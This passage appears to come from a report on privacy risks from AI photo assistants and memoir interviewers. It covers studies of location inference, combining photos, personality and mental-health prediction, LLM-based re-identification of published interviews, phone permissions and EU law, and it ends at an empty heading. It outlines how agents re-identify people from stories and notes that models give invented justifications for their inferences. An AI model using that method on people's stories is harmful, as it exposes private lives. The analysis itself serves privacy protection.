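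To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues removed from the collection every photo by a photographer who also had a photo in the test. On a street-level benchmark, one leading specialised tool's accuracy at naming the country fell from 73% to 47%. Removing the same number of photos at random made almost no difference. Two general models that never used the collection, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, moved up to first and second place. A chatbot that anyone can open was therefore at least as good as the specialised tools, which earlier rankings had made look like the main threat.

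Jiang and colleagues treat the photographer's other pictures as contamination, which is right for testing whether software recognises places. A photo service, though, has those pictures legitimately. If one of Marta's photos has lost its coordinates, the service can compare it with hundreds of others from the same phone, many of which still have theirs. The inflated scores may therefore better indicate what a company holding her whole album could do. Marta might welcome this when sorting scans of old holiday prints, and Google's setting for estimating missing locations exists for such cases. But removing the coordinates from one sensitive photo, of a clinic for example, does little to hide where she took it if she took ten others outside the same building.

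### Adding pictures together

A model can infer some facts only from a series of pictures. For example, Tomas's photos might show the box on his shelf in March. In May he is drinking water at a party where everyone else has wine, in July a hospital car park is visible behind him, and by September his jacket is too big. Each picture is harmless or at least ambiguous on its own, but in date order they look like the course of an illness.

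Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025), in *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, call such a sequence a "privacy chain". Their software writes notes on each image, links those about the same person, car or tattoo, and arranges them by time, much as a photo assistant does when it builds events. The result is a narrative of where somebody went, what they wore and who was with them. Even general descriptions of the images contained identifying details, so the software does not need intrusive questions to produce these notes.

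Liu and colleagues tried this with six open models on about 11,000 photos of 100 celebrities, 1,500 photos of cars and 1,451 of tattoos. Celebrities are a special case because the web is full of captioned pictures of people like David Beckham, so models can learn their faces in training. They have no such knowledge of Tomas. But a stranger building a chain has to work out who is in each picture and when it was taken, while a photo service already has this information because Marta has typed "Tomas" under his face and her phone has dated every picture.

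In the real albums that Yan and colleagues studied, most of the facts that volunteers listed about themselves took more than two photos to infer. A person who checks each picture before uploading it, and sees nothing wrong with any of them, may therefore still disclose most of what can be inferred from the album.

*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to quantify the privacy risk from combinations of details within a single image. Its first example is a hospital photo showing a patient's wristband, a room number and an unusual treatment device. None of these alone identifies the patient, but together they may narrow the possibilities to a few people. The paper sorts details into four levels and weights each detail by its level.

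| Level | What it covers | Examples | Weight | Range of final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies a person on its own | Recognisable face, passport number | 330 | 0.711 to 1 |
| 2 | Points to a person, or reveals something sensitive about one | Full name, medical condition | 30 | 0.514 to 0.711 |
| 3 | Helps to identify or profile someone in combination | Age, gender, occupation, location clues | 5 | 0.292 to 0.514 |
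| 4 | Usually harmless, private in some contexts | Belongings, home interior | 1 | 0 to 0.292 |

The most serious detail in the image determines the score's range, and the combined weight of all the details determines where the score falls within it. In Tomas's birthday photo, his face contributes 330, the evidence of illness 30, his age 5 and the kitchen 1, for a total of 366. If Marta crops out his face, the total drops to 36 and the photo moves from Level 1 to Level 2. The last step converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, using a square root so that the first few extra details raise the score more than later ones.

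The scheme ranks some photos oddly because its weights make any number of lower-level details count for less than one detail from the level above. Tsaprazlis and colleagues cite the finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Yet all three are Level 3 details, so a photo revealing them would score below one that showed only a full name. Nearly every picture in a family album has a recognisable face, and an ordinary portrait would outrank a photo of a named prescription with no face in it.

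Still, the scheme is useful for testing whether models detect risk at all. The researchers asked eight models to score 6,736 images. Without guidance, GPT-5.2 put 32% of them at the right level and Gemini 3 Flash 40%, and both scored too low on average, by 0.20 and 0.17 respectively. When given an explanation of the four levels, they reached 63% and 70%, and most of the bias disappeared. Both still tended to rate privacy risk as either high or low. They gave high scores to credit cards, even those with no visible name, and low scores to images that were risky only because of a combination of details. When the researchers told Gemini to treat all faces as anonymous, it often scored medical scenes close to zero.

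These figures are harder to interpret because Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the two models that labelled the images. Human volunteers checked only 65 of the images, agreeing with Gemini's labels about 75% of the time and with each other 87% of the time. They found the Level 3 details especially hard to agree on. Even so, a service that relied on a model to keep sensitive photos out of its notes would probably flag the passport but miss the waiting room. If it scored each image separately, it would also miss a chain like the one from March to September.

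### Why the model's explanation may not help

Suppose the service has noted that Tomas is ill, and Marta asks how it reached that conclusion. It will give her a reason, perhaps the water glass in the party picture, but the available tests suggest that she shouldn't rely on that reason being accurate. Without an accurate reason, she may not be able to judge the conclusion or know which picture to delete.

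Talreja and colleagues had their expert players list the clues that led them to each location, producing 800 lists. They scored each model's lists out of 100 by how well they matched an expert's. Two experts' lists for the same scene scored about 57 on average when compared with each other, since different clues can lead to the same place. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40, even though it had named the right country nine times out of ten. As a baseline, the researchers had a language model write clues for each location without seeing the photo, and it scored 18. Several small open models scored only slightly higher.

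The models tended to settle on a location first and then supply reasons, some of which referred to things that were not in the picture. They also treated common features as if only one country had them. Even correct answers could come with invented evidence, so a correct answer does not show that the explanation is accurate.

Zhang and colleagues asked a model which objects in a video had led to its answer, then hid every object of that kind and asked again. Hiding an object that had helped should make the answers less accurate, and hiding televisions did lower accuracy on income by 5 percentage points. In the model's explanations, mobile phones made 92.9% of the contribution to its answers about location, but hiding them made those answers more accurate by 8.6 points. Across objects, the stated contributions matched the measured effects fairly well for gender (a correlation of 0.71) and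 barely at all for location (0.17).

Zhang and colleagues' test does not quite establish their conclusion that a plausible explanation can mask the model's real reasoning, though the conclusion may be true. The test measures whether an object helped the model answer correctly. A phone could have strongly influenced the answers but made them less accurate, in which case the model described its reasoning correctly and the reasoning was bad. The invented clues in the location study are better evidence that a model's explanation can differ from its actual reasoning.

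In either case, Marta can't tell from the explanation whether the evidence is any good, and if she deletes the picture it mentions, the model may still reach the same conclusion from other evidence. The model's confidence isn't a reliable guide either. In the video study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence about gender correlated with its accuracy when it worked from sampled frames (0.63) but not when it was given the whole video (-0.04). One of the Qwen models was wrong about people's jobs more often when its confidence was higher.

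### When the inference is wrong

A false inference about Tomas can harm him as much as a true one, even though it doesn't reveal a secret. If the service wrongly notes that he has diabetes, Marta may mention it to their mother or print it in the family book. If the note reaches an insurer or an employer, he would face the consequences of an illness he doesn't have.

Even a fairly accurate model can be wrong about most of the people it flags for a sensitive trait. If 10 of the 120 people in Marta's photos have a certain illness, and a model classifies 80% of the ill people and 80% of the healthy people correctly, it flags 8 people who are ill and 22 who are not. Of the 30 people whose records now mention the illness, 22 are healthy. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens with any condition that few people have, and PRISM gives no reason to think that models reach 80% accuracy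 on health.

People whose lives fit the usual associations less well will also be misjudged more often. The woman with the slow shot of the railings was labelled single because nobody else was in the video. Zhang and colleagues say this could matter in advertising, where a system that underestimates someone's income or education may stop showing them well-paid jobs. Human judges in the video study made the same kind of error, assigning 16% of the contributors to marketing and sales when fewer than 2% worked there. But each judge saw ten videos, whereas one model may apply the same association to every album a company holds.

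A system can avoid many of these errors by leaving the field blank. When Zhang and colleagues allowed their models to answer "unknown", most gave that answer for marital status on more than half of the videos, and some did so on nearly all of them. Google's policy that Gemini should avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters follows similar reasoning. A blank is a minor inconvenience for Marta, who knows whether her brother is married and can type it in. Blanks are a bigger problem for the company, because they make a service marketed as knowing the user's life look less impressive.

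## What models can learn from a life story

A model that sees Tomas drinking water at a party has to guess why. In the recordings, Marta explains that he gave up wine the spring he turned fifty, because of the illness, and that their mother still doesn't know. That gives the software a date, a reason, a family relationship and a secret. An album might contain clues to the first three, but scattered over months of pictures, and photos rarely show why anybody did anything. People telling their life story also say who everyone is, as Marta does by name. Software that works from photos misses many of the people in an album owner's life.

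### An interviewer that asks for sensitive facts

The psychologist Dan McAdams wrote the Life Story Interview to study how people make sense of their lives. Participants divide their life into chapters, then describe scenes such as a high point, a low point and a turning point, and finally talk about their future, troubles and beliefs. *GUIDELLM* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns this script into 23 sessions for an AI interviewer, which writes a chapter of an autobiography from each session.

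The session on health starts with the question "Have you or a close family member ever faced a significant health problem?" and then covers how the problem developed and how the person dealt with doctors and hospitals. Other sessions ask about the speaker's greatest loss, worst regret, religious beliefs and political views. Much of this is special category data. A photo assistant may come across such facts while looking for a tyre size, but this interviewer asks for them. It has good reason to, since a memoir that left out every illness and death would be a poor one, and McAdams's script included the same questions long before chatbots existed.

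A human biographer could use the same script, but the software also systematically extracts each event from the answers, with its date, the people involved and a description. It merges the event with those it already has and looks for gaps. If the speaker has skipped their youth, the software asks about it. If a name keeps coming up, it asks why that person matters. For example, if Marta mentioned Tomas in six stories, the software could ask about him in the seventh.

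A second model labels the emotion in each reply, such as fear or sadness, and scores its strength from 0 to 1 so that the interviewer can adjust its tone. The interviewer also has instructions to use psychotherapy techniques, and one of the system's internal prompts describes the conversation as one between a doctor and a patient. However, the maker of a memoir app does not have a doctor's professional duty of confidentiality.

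Duan and colleagues tested the interviewer mostly on simulated people. GPT-4 played Barack Obama, Jane Eyre and the Australian writer Catherine Helen Spence, answering from their books. GuideLLM's interviews touched on 86% of the important dates in Obama's memoir, compared with 57% for the best ordinary chatbots, and on 37% of Spence's, compared with 21%. The results show that the questions are thorough, but not how much a real person would answer, because simulated people don't avoid questions that are painful.

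Forty-five people also tried GuideLLM, spending eight minutes with it and eight with GPT-4o talking about a happy childhood memory. More of them preferred GuideLLM's fluency (40% against 33%), but fewer found it more comforting (31% against 40%). The researchers didn't ask them about illness, loss or regret, so the sessions that matter most for privacy remain untested on real people.

### Do people tell software more than they tell a person?

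The best-known evidence that people are more willing to open up to a program than to a person predates today's chatbots. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people answer an animated interviewer's questions in a health screening. Some participants believed a program was running the interviewer, and others believed a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was a program reported less fear of disclosing things and made less effort to look good, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. This is probably because they felt nobody was judging them.

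Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) found in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* that confiding in what they thought was a chatbot did people as much good as confiding in a person. A person typed the replies in both cases. The result gives people a reason to use chatbots, but no particular reason to tell them more than they would tell a person.

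Neither experiment resembles ten hours of memoir interviews with today's models. A niece interviewing her uncle knows which stories to ask for and can share some of her own, but there are things he won't tell her because she is his niece.

Some transcripts show that people can be candid with an AI interviewer. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted about work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found people doubting their own technical skills and criticising their colleagues. Several described their project fully only after the AI asked follow-up questions. A good human interviewer might have learned just as much from them. But few families can afford one for ten hours, so AI interviewers may lead many more people to record such details.

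### Facts the speaker never states

Models can also infer facts that a writer never stated. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments from 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model names the city. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labour and in far less time. The researchers also warned that a chatbot could collect such facts by steering a conversation with harmless-looking questions.

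Accuracy has not obviously risen much since then, perhaps because it had little room to rise. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 system called AutoProfiler, in which four AI agents together extract sensitive attributes from a person's posts with 85–92% accuracy. The two tests used different data, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The bigger change is that software can now do the whole job with little human help.

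These scores matter less for a memoir than for anonymous comments. Marta tells the interviewer her age, town and job in the first ten minutes, so nobody needs to infer them. Inference adds more about things a speaker doesn't mention or isn't aware of, such as money, a failing marriage, or their own personality and state of mind.

### Personality and mental health

Most personality research uses the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry and feel distress). The largest set of life stories in this field comes from a St. Louis study in which adults aged 55 to 64 talked about their lives for about 20 minutes and filled in a 240-item personality questionnaire.

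Two overlapping research teams trained software to predict the questionnaire scores from the transcripts. Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, used 1,332 interviews and tested their system on 266 they had held back. Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, used about 1,400. The table gives R², the share of the differences between people's scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average score for everyone.

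| Trait | Arumugam and colleagues | Hussain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Neuroticism | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Neuroticism, the trait most closely tied to mental health, was the easiest to predict in one study and almost impossible in the other, even though both drew on the same set of interviews. The teams used different software and divided the data differently. Even within Hussain and colleagues' study, replacing one component of the software cut the score for predicting neuroticism from 0.52 to 0.18. A company that bought such a tool couldn't assume it would work as well on its customers as it had in a study.

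A third analysis of these interviews, *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews*, reports correlations above 0.40 between its predictions and the questionnaire, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings by people who knew the participants also gave the predictions some support. But the stories did not predict diagnoses of personality disorder well, apart from moderate results for borderline personality disorder.

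These systems needed training on hundreds of interviews, but ordinary chatbots can attempt the same task without it. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models rate people's personalities from daily video diaries and from spontaneous streams of thought. The models' ratings matched people's self-ratings about as well as ratings by other people usually do. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study did not compare the models with friends or family, or check whether the models did equally well across age, gender and race.

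In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 adults under 41 to spend about a minute a day describing the most significant event of their day. Six models then rated the transcripts for signs of psychological problems. Averaged over those problems, the models' ratings correlated with people's own reports at 0.42 when comparing different people, and at 0.28 when comparing the same person on different days. Distress was the easiest to detect, while the results for antagonism and rigid perfectionism were less convincing. The ratings were also related to what trainee clinicians had found in interviews, so they reflected more than how people describe themselves on a form.

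A correlation of 0.42 is respectable for a group but a weak basis for judging any one person. If scores follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even for openness, where Arumugam and colleagues' system reached 0.60, it would be right only 70% of the time. Its openness predictions had a typical error of 14.8 points on a scale from 0 to 192, compared with about 18 from predicting the average for everyone. For neuroticism, using the interview gave almost no improvement over predicting the average.

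Whether that is good enough depends on who is using it. When a psychologist studies a thousand people, many of the errors can cancel out. But a memoir service that noted "probably depressed" in Marta's record would be making a claim about her, and she would bear the consequences if it was wrong.

More material may not solve the problem. At the pace of the St. Louis interviews, Marta's ten hours would come to about 75,000 words, thirty times the length of the average transcript. Hussain and colleagues found that R² for extraversion rose from 0.35 in the group with the shortest interviews to 0.62 in the group with the longest, but predictions of conscientiousness did not improve with length. In all of these studies, the person being rated was the speaker, whereas a model that rated Tomas from the recordings would have only his sister's view of him.

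### Finding the person behind a story

To re-identify someone from a life story, a model picks out details that might appear in public records, such as an unusual job, a project or an event. It then searches the web for people who fit, compares each candidate with the rest of the story, and either gives a name or stops without one. Many of these steps look like ordinary research, which makes them hard for AI companies to block.

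Li tried this on the 125 published interviews with scientists. Twenty-four mentioned a publication, and Li's system linked six of those to a specific work. Some of the works were theses with a single author, so the link identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues then tested a different system on 33 of the same scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews, which also cover creative professionals and the general workforce.

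| Material | People tried | Accepted matches | Wrong or doubtful | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' interviews, Li | 24 | 6 | 1 | A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the search |
| Scientists' interviews, Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 9 | 2 | The researchers judged the matches themselves |
| All the interviews, Wen and Li | 1,250 | 43 | Unknown | Nobody has confirmed who the interviewees are |
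| Hacker News users, Lermen and colleagues | 338 | 226 | 25 | These users had made their identities public |

The last row is about a technology forum where many people write under pseudonyms. Lermen and colleagues chose users who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, so that the matches could be checked, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. Such people are probably easier to find than those who try to stay hidden, as the researchers acknowledge. The 3.4% in the third row is closer to the risk a random participant in a published interview might face, though it counts only matches where the same person appeared in at least three of Wen and Li's four runs. That rule removes lucky guesses, but a model can still make the same mistake in three runs.

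To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. The five best of the 15 model set-ups they tested named the right person in 47–48% of cases. Three models that anyone can download named the right person in 15–28% of cases even with web search turned off, because they had learned about these people in training.

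More than half of the sample were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. Because so many had a public profile, the result does not estimate the risk for the general public. The risk also varied greatly by job. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Professors are easier to identify because they have searchable publications that few others share, while actors share each film with a large cast.

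The amount someone reveals also matters. In another of Lermen and colleagues' tests, the software had to match two sets of film comments by the same Reddit user. When tuned so that 90% of its answers were right, it matched 3% of the users who mentioned only one film in both sets and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more. A life story contains many more such details than a few film reviews.

Models also name the wrong people. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right name appeared in the search results but the model chose another answer, and 82% of the time that answer was a specific other person. If the story concerned an addiction or an affair, a stranger would be linked to it. However, the models' confidence ratings were fairly good at identifying weak guesses. Six of the set-ups were right 89–97% of the time on answers that the model had marked as high confidence. Someone using the method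 on thousands of stories could therefore discard the doubtful matches and keep a fairly reliable list.

Li reported the findings to Anthropic and suggested taking the interviews down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description, but as of early January 2026 it had left the interviews online. Li objects that the interview script for the general workforce included a promise that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which many would take to mean they would be anonymous.

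Marta's recordings are not on the internet, so a stranger has nothing to identify her from. Re-identification becomes a risk if the company publishes, sells or leaks stories that it considers anonymous because it has removed the names.

### Marta's story without the names

Suppose Marta says this in one of her recordings:

> Dad shut the bakery in Velmar in 2002, after the flood. I gave up my place at the conservatory to help him, and I've taught the cello in town ever since. My daughter Ana won the regional chess title at eleven, the same spring Tomas turned fifty and got ill. He told me about his illness before he told his wife.

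The company removes the names of the people and the town:

> Dad shut the bakery in [town] in 2002, after the flood. I gave up my place at the conservatory to help him, and I've taught the cello in town ever since. My daughter won the regional chess title at eleven, the same spring my brother turned fifty and got ill. He told me he was ill before he told his wife.

None of the remaining details is especially rare. But suppose, using invented figures, that the country has 300 cello teachers and one person in 500 grew up in a family with a bakery. If the two facts are unrelated, we would expect only 0.6 cello teachers from such a family, so Marta may well be the only one. If one parent in 2,000 has a child with a regional chess title, the expected number drops to 0.0003. In general, each unrelated detail divides the number of people who fit, so three ordinary details can be enough to identify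 someone.

A model may struggle to find Marta even if she is the only person who fits the story. It would need public sources, perhaps a newspaper report about the flooded bakery, a list of chess winners and a music school's staff page. If these are online, it could check whether a cello teacher has the same surname as the baker, but otherwise it would probably fail. One of Marta's neighbours, though, would recognise her from the first two sentences without searching.

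Masking names is therefore weak protection. Wen and Li ran a standard masking tool on 143 of their artificial interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. After masking, at least one model still named the right person in 85% of them, because the combination of a job, a project and a time period was enough to identify the person.

In Marta's paragraph, the bakery, the cello and the chess title would lead someone to her. Once they had identified her, the illness and the fact that Tomas told his sister before his wife could do harm. Deleting those last two facts would protect Tomas but leave Marta identifiable. Changing "cello" to "music", "chess" to "a competition" and "bakery" to "shop" would make her much harder to find, but would also remove most of what makes the story hers.

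## What users agree to when they grant access

Marta had to answer a permission request on her phone before the service could caption any of her photos. She tapped "Allow" because she wanted the family book. That gave the app access to 3,000 files, and the phone's software doesn't limit which models the company then runs on them. It is less clear whether she also agreed to a note about her brother's diabetes, because the request didn't mention one and European law requires more of a company than getting a user to tap a button.

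### Permissions on Android and iPhones

Apps on both kinds of phone run in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which they can't read the user's photos, contacts or location. An app must request access to any of these, and the operating system displays the request so that the app can't fake the answer. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) explains that both systems ask the user the first time an app needs access, and that an app granted lasting access can use it repeatedly without asking again.

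Recent versions of both systems let users give an app access to only some of their photos. Marta could select 200 pictures for the book and leave out her screenshots. An app that uses a photo picker needs no permission for the library, because the operating system displays the photos and gives the app only the ones the user selects.

Partial access suits someone who wants to post one picture, but it suits an assistant less well because users have to know in advance which photos will matter. Woodward would have been unlikely to select a photo of his licence plate in case he needed it at a tyre shop. Partial access also doesn't limit what a model infers from the photos users do select. Marta would certainly choose Tomas's birthday photo for a family book, and a model could draw inferences from the medicine box on the shelf behind him.

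Android's dialog states the type of data an app is requesting but not why. Google recommends that apps explain the request before asking again after a refusal, but doesn't require this. Apple requires developers to write a sentence of explanation, which appears in the dialog, and rejects apps that lack one. It sets few requirements for the content, so "To help you tell your story" would probably be accepted. Radway and colleagues note that developers mostly write about the benefits.

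Neither Apple nor Google requires the permission dialog to cover what the developer may infer, how long it will keep the results or who else will get them. Developers do have to declare in the app store what they collect and whether they share it. But Google says it "cannot make determinations on behalf of the developers" about how they handle data, and Apple can't see what happens on their servers either. Apple's App Privacy Report, a log on the phone, records each time an app opens the photo library but not which photos it reads.

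A decent argument for short permission dialogs is that few people would read a long one. But a short dialog also leaves out the fact that full access covers future pictures. If a user grants full access in January and photographs a hospital letter months later, the app can read that photo too.

### What happened when people saw the inferences

Radway and colleagues built an app called Priva-See to find out what a company could infer from ordinary permissions, and whether people would still grant those permissions after seeing the results. They modelled it on what they think advertising companies would do. Unlike an advertising company, they showed each user some of the system's inferences and then deleted all the data.

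The study recruited 465 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their camera roll, calendar, contacts and location. They then installed Priva-See and gave it at least partial access to all four, and to their reminders if they used an iPhone.

The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and only ten photos. It prioritised screenshots, favourites and photos in folders with words like "private" or "secret" in their names. It also used the coordinates saved in the photos to guess where the owner lived, then looked for pictures taken far from home. If a photo appeared to show a receipt or an identity document, the app sharpened it so that a model could read the text.

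Two open models from Meta's Llama family, one for text and one for images, then made guesses about sensitive subjects such as health, politics and relationships. The system picked the five guesses that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. This took less than three minutes on average. Participants rated how accurate each guess was and how comfortable they were with it, and read the model's explanation of it. They then deleted the app and answered the original questions again.

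Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. Up to a fifth of the inferences concerned health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, which are special category data under the GDPR. The system correctly inferred treatment for ADHD from one participant's calendar entry, "Happy 2 Months on Concerta". It inferred from a repeated entry with somebody's name and the word "ozempic" that the user or someone close to them was taking that drug. Another participant learned that the system had inferred a sister-in-law's pregnancy from an ultrasound appointment.

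Wrong assumptions about income were the most common source of error, accounting for a third of the inaccuracies. The model often assumed that people living in rich areas were rich. In 11.9% of the inaccuracies, it attributed to the participant a fact that was true of someone else. For example, it decided from some photos that a participant had a close connection to a horse, but the person next to the horse was the participant's daughter. An advertiser might not mind that mistake, but it would matter more to Marta if the service recorded Tomas's diabetes under her name.

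#### How much comfort fell

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the comfort ratings. Its published coefficients can be used to calculate the chance that a typical participant would be somewhat or very comfortable with each permission.

| Permission for a social media app | Before Priva-See | After Priva-See |
|---|---|---|
| Camera roll | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar | 41% | 24% |
| Location | 40% | 24% |
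| Contacts | 19% | 12% |

Comfort with sharing fell most for the camera roll, where it had been highest. Afterwards, people were about as wary of sharing photos as of sharing their calendar or location. Perhaps they had thought of an album as a set of pictures and now thought of it as a source of facts. The contacts row is the least reliable, because its published margins of error are dozens of times smaller than those for the other rows, which often indicates a problem fitting the model.

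Answering a final, optional question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they wouldn't. About a quarter of the second group explained that they were already careful. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing data than before.

Participants stated these intentions minutes after a slightly unnerving experience, and nobody checked what they did the next time an app asked for their photos. Radway and colleagues, who had arranged the experience, acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern to please them. The study also had no comparison group that answered the same questions twice without seeing any inferences, so some of the fall could come from spending half an hour thinking about privacy.

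#### What the accuracy figures mean

Participants judged the accuracy themselves, which is sensible for facts about their own lives but has drawbacks. Nearly a quarter of the inferences concerned "you or someone close to you", and most people know somebody who has had a loan problem or a chronic illness. Some others weren't inferences at all. For example, the system read a participant's car insurance policy number off a card in a photo.

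Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study in which major data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, were right only 24.4% of the time. The comparison probably favours Priva-See, because it could make any five claims, while the brokers had to put everyone in the correct gender and age bracket.

The study also provides less evidence about photos than the fall in comfort might suggest. Photos appeared in only 15.1% of the models' explanations, compared with 36.3% for location. The models had only ten pictures alongside thousands of calendar entries and contacts, so a system with the whole album would presumably use photos more. The explanations also may not reflect what the models relied on, as the tests of location and video models showed.

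The researchers regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound on what a large company could achieve. That is probably right for a given question, because they used fairly old models, little computing power and a tiny sample of each album. But a company that needs an income figure for every user can't limit itself to the five things it is surest of.

#### Accurate inferences bothered people less

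In an earlier study of online tracking, which Radway and colleagues cite, people found accurate inferences creepy and were relieved by wrong ones. With Priva-See, by contrast, participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences and only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, though the overall correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak (0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match).

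This is partly because many accurate inferences were dull. One participant didn't mind the system knowing which sector they worked in because "most people know this about me". In 65.3% of cases where people were uncomfortable with an accurate inference, they said the information was sensitive or private. One objected to an inference about addiction recovery because it could expose people they knew. Wrong inferences caused a different worry. One participant, who described themselves as "so broke", didn't want the tax authorities or a burglar to believe the system's overestimate of their income.

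The paper concludes that willingness to share fell most when people found the inferences both accurate and uncomfortable, but its figures support the role of discomfort better than that of accuracy. For the camera roll, calendar and location, discomfort with the inferences was clearly associated with a larger fall, while the effect of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to have reacted more to what the system inferred than to how often it was right.

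Radway and colleagues recommend that permission dialogs describe the privacy consequences as well as the benefits. For example, a location request could warn that the app can probably work out where the user lives and works. They also suggest letting people preview inferences on their own phones before granting access. Their results support the preview better than the warning, because participants reacted to claims about their own lives. The study didn't test a general warning, which might have much less effect.

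### When agreement counts as consent

A user in the EU who taps "Allow" has not necessarily given legally valid consent, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

Consent is free only if the user can refuse without suffering for it. A memoir service can reasonably require photos to make a photo book, but it would have a much weaker case for refusing to make the book unless she also let it use the photos for advertising. Consent is specific if it covers a stated purpose, so her agreement to the book doesn't extend to product development. Consent is informed only if she knows at least who is collecting the data, what they are collecting and why, and that she can withdraw her consent. Unambiguous consent requires a clear action, which rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes.

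A company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the user consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Tapping "Allow" is a clear action, but the user learns almost nothing from it about the purposes of the access, so the app needs to explain them separately.

Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and companies often prefer others. One is that the processing is necessary to carry out a contract, such as when a customer orders a book and sends the pictures for it. Another is legitimate interests, which requires a company to have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. Meta relies on this ground to train AI on the public posts of adults in the EU, who have to object if they don't want their posts used. So even if a company never asked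 a user for consent, its processing may have been lawful, or the company may at least believe it was.

#### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

To process special category data, a company must meet one of a short list of exceptions as well as having an ordinary legal ground. For a private album, the realistic exception is explicit consent, meaning an express statement such as "I agree that you may analyse information about my health in these recordings".

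In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules for special category data also apply to data that can reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required people who ran certain publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. A name is not special category data, but a reader who sees a man's name next to another man's can deduce something about their sexual orientation.

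That is very close to what a vision-language model does. If a cousin's wedding photo shows two grooms, or a photo of Tomas's shelf shows a box of metformin, a service can infer a protected fact in one step.

The Court went further in 2023, holding that the restriction applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was looking for it. It added that when a company collects a mixed set of data in bulk and can't separate the items at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the restriction. In 2024 it decided that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data about the customer, even though the medicine might be for someone else. By that reasoning, the rules would still cover the photo even though the metformin might belong to Tomas's wife.

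One objection is that almost every family album would then count as special category data. This seems contrary to the GDPR's preamble, which says that photographs are biometric data only when somebody processes them with technology meant to identify or authenticate a person. European regulators' guidance on video surveillance, which predates the 2022 ruling, likewise advises that footage of a person in a wheelchair doesn't automatically fall under the stricter rules, but does if somebody uses it to deduce special category data.

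The purpose-based approach is easier to follow, because a company can store a wedding photo without legal advice. It also gives less protection now that general-purpose captioning can produce the deduction by accident. The courts haven't settled how the rulings apply to an assistant that indexes a whole camera roll. A cautious company would ask Marta for explicit consent before indexing her photos, but her consent would cover only her own data, and most of the sensitive facts in her album are about other people.

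#### Reading the phone itself

A second set of EU rules, usually called the ePrivacy rules, applies first. A company needs consent to read information stored on someone's device, unless it strictly needs to do so for a service the user has explicitly requested. It can't rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. Marta's situation therefore involves four steps.

| What happens | Which rules apply | What the company needs from Marta |
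|---|---|---|
| The app opens her photo library | The phone's permission system | A tap on "Allow" |
| The company reads files on her phone | ePrivacy rules | Consent, unless a service she asked for strictly requires it |
| The company uses her personal data | GDPR | Consent, unless it has another ground such as a contract |
| The company uses or infers facts about her health, religion and so on | GDPR rules on special category data | Explicit consent, with few exceptions |

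One well-written screen could cover the last three. A company that treats the first as settling the second takes a risk, as Meta discovered in Italy.

### Italy's fine on Meta

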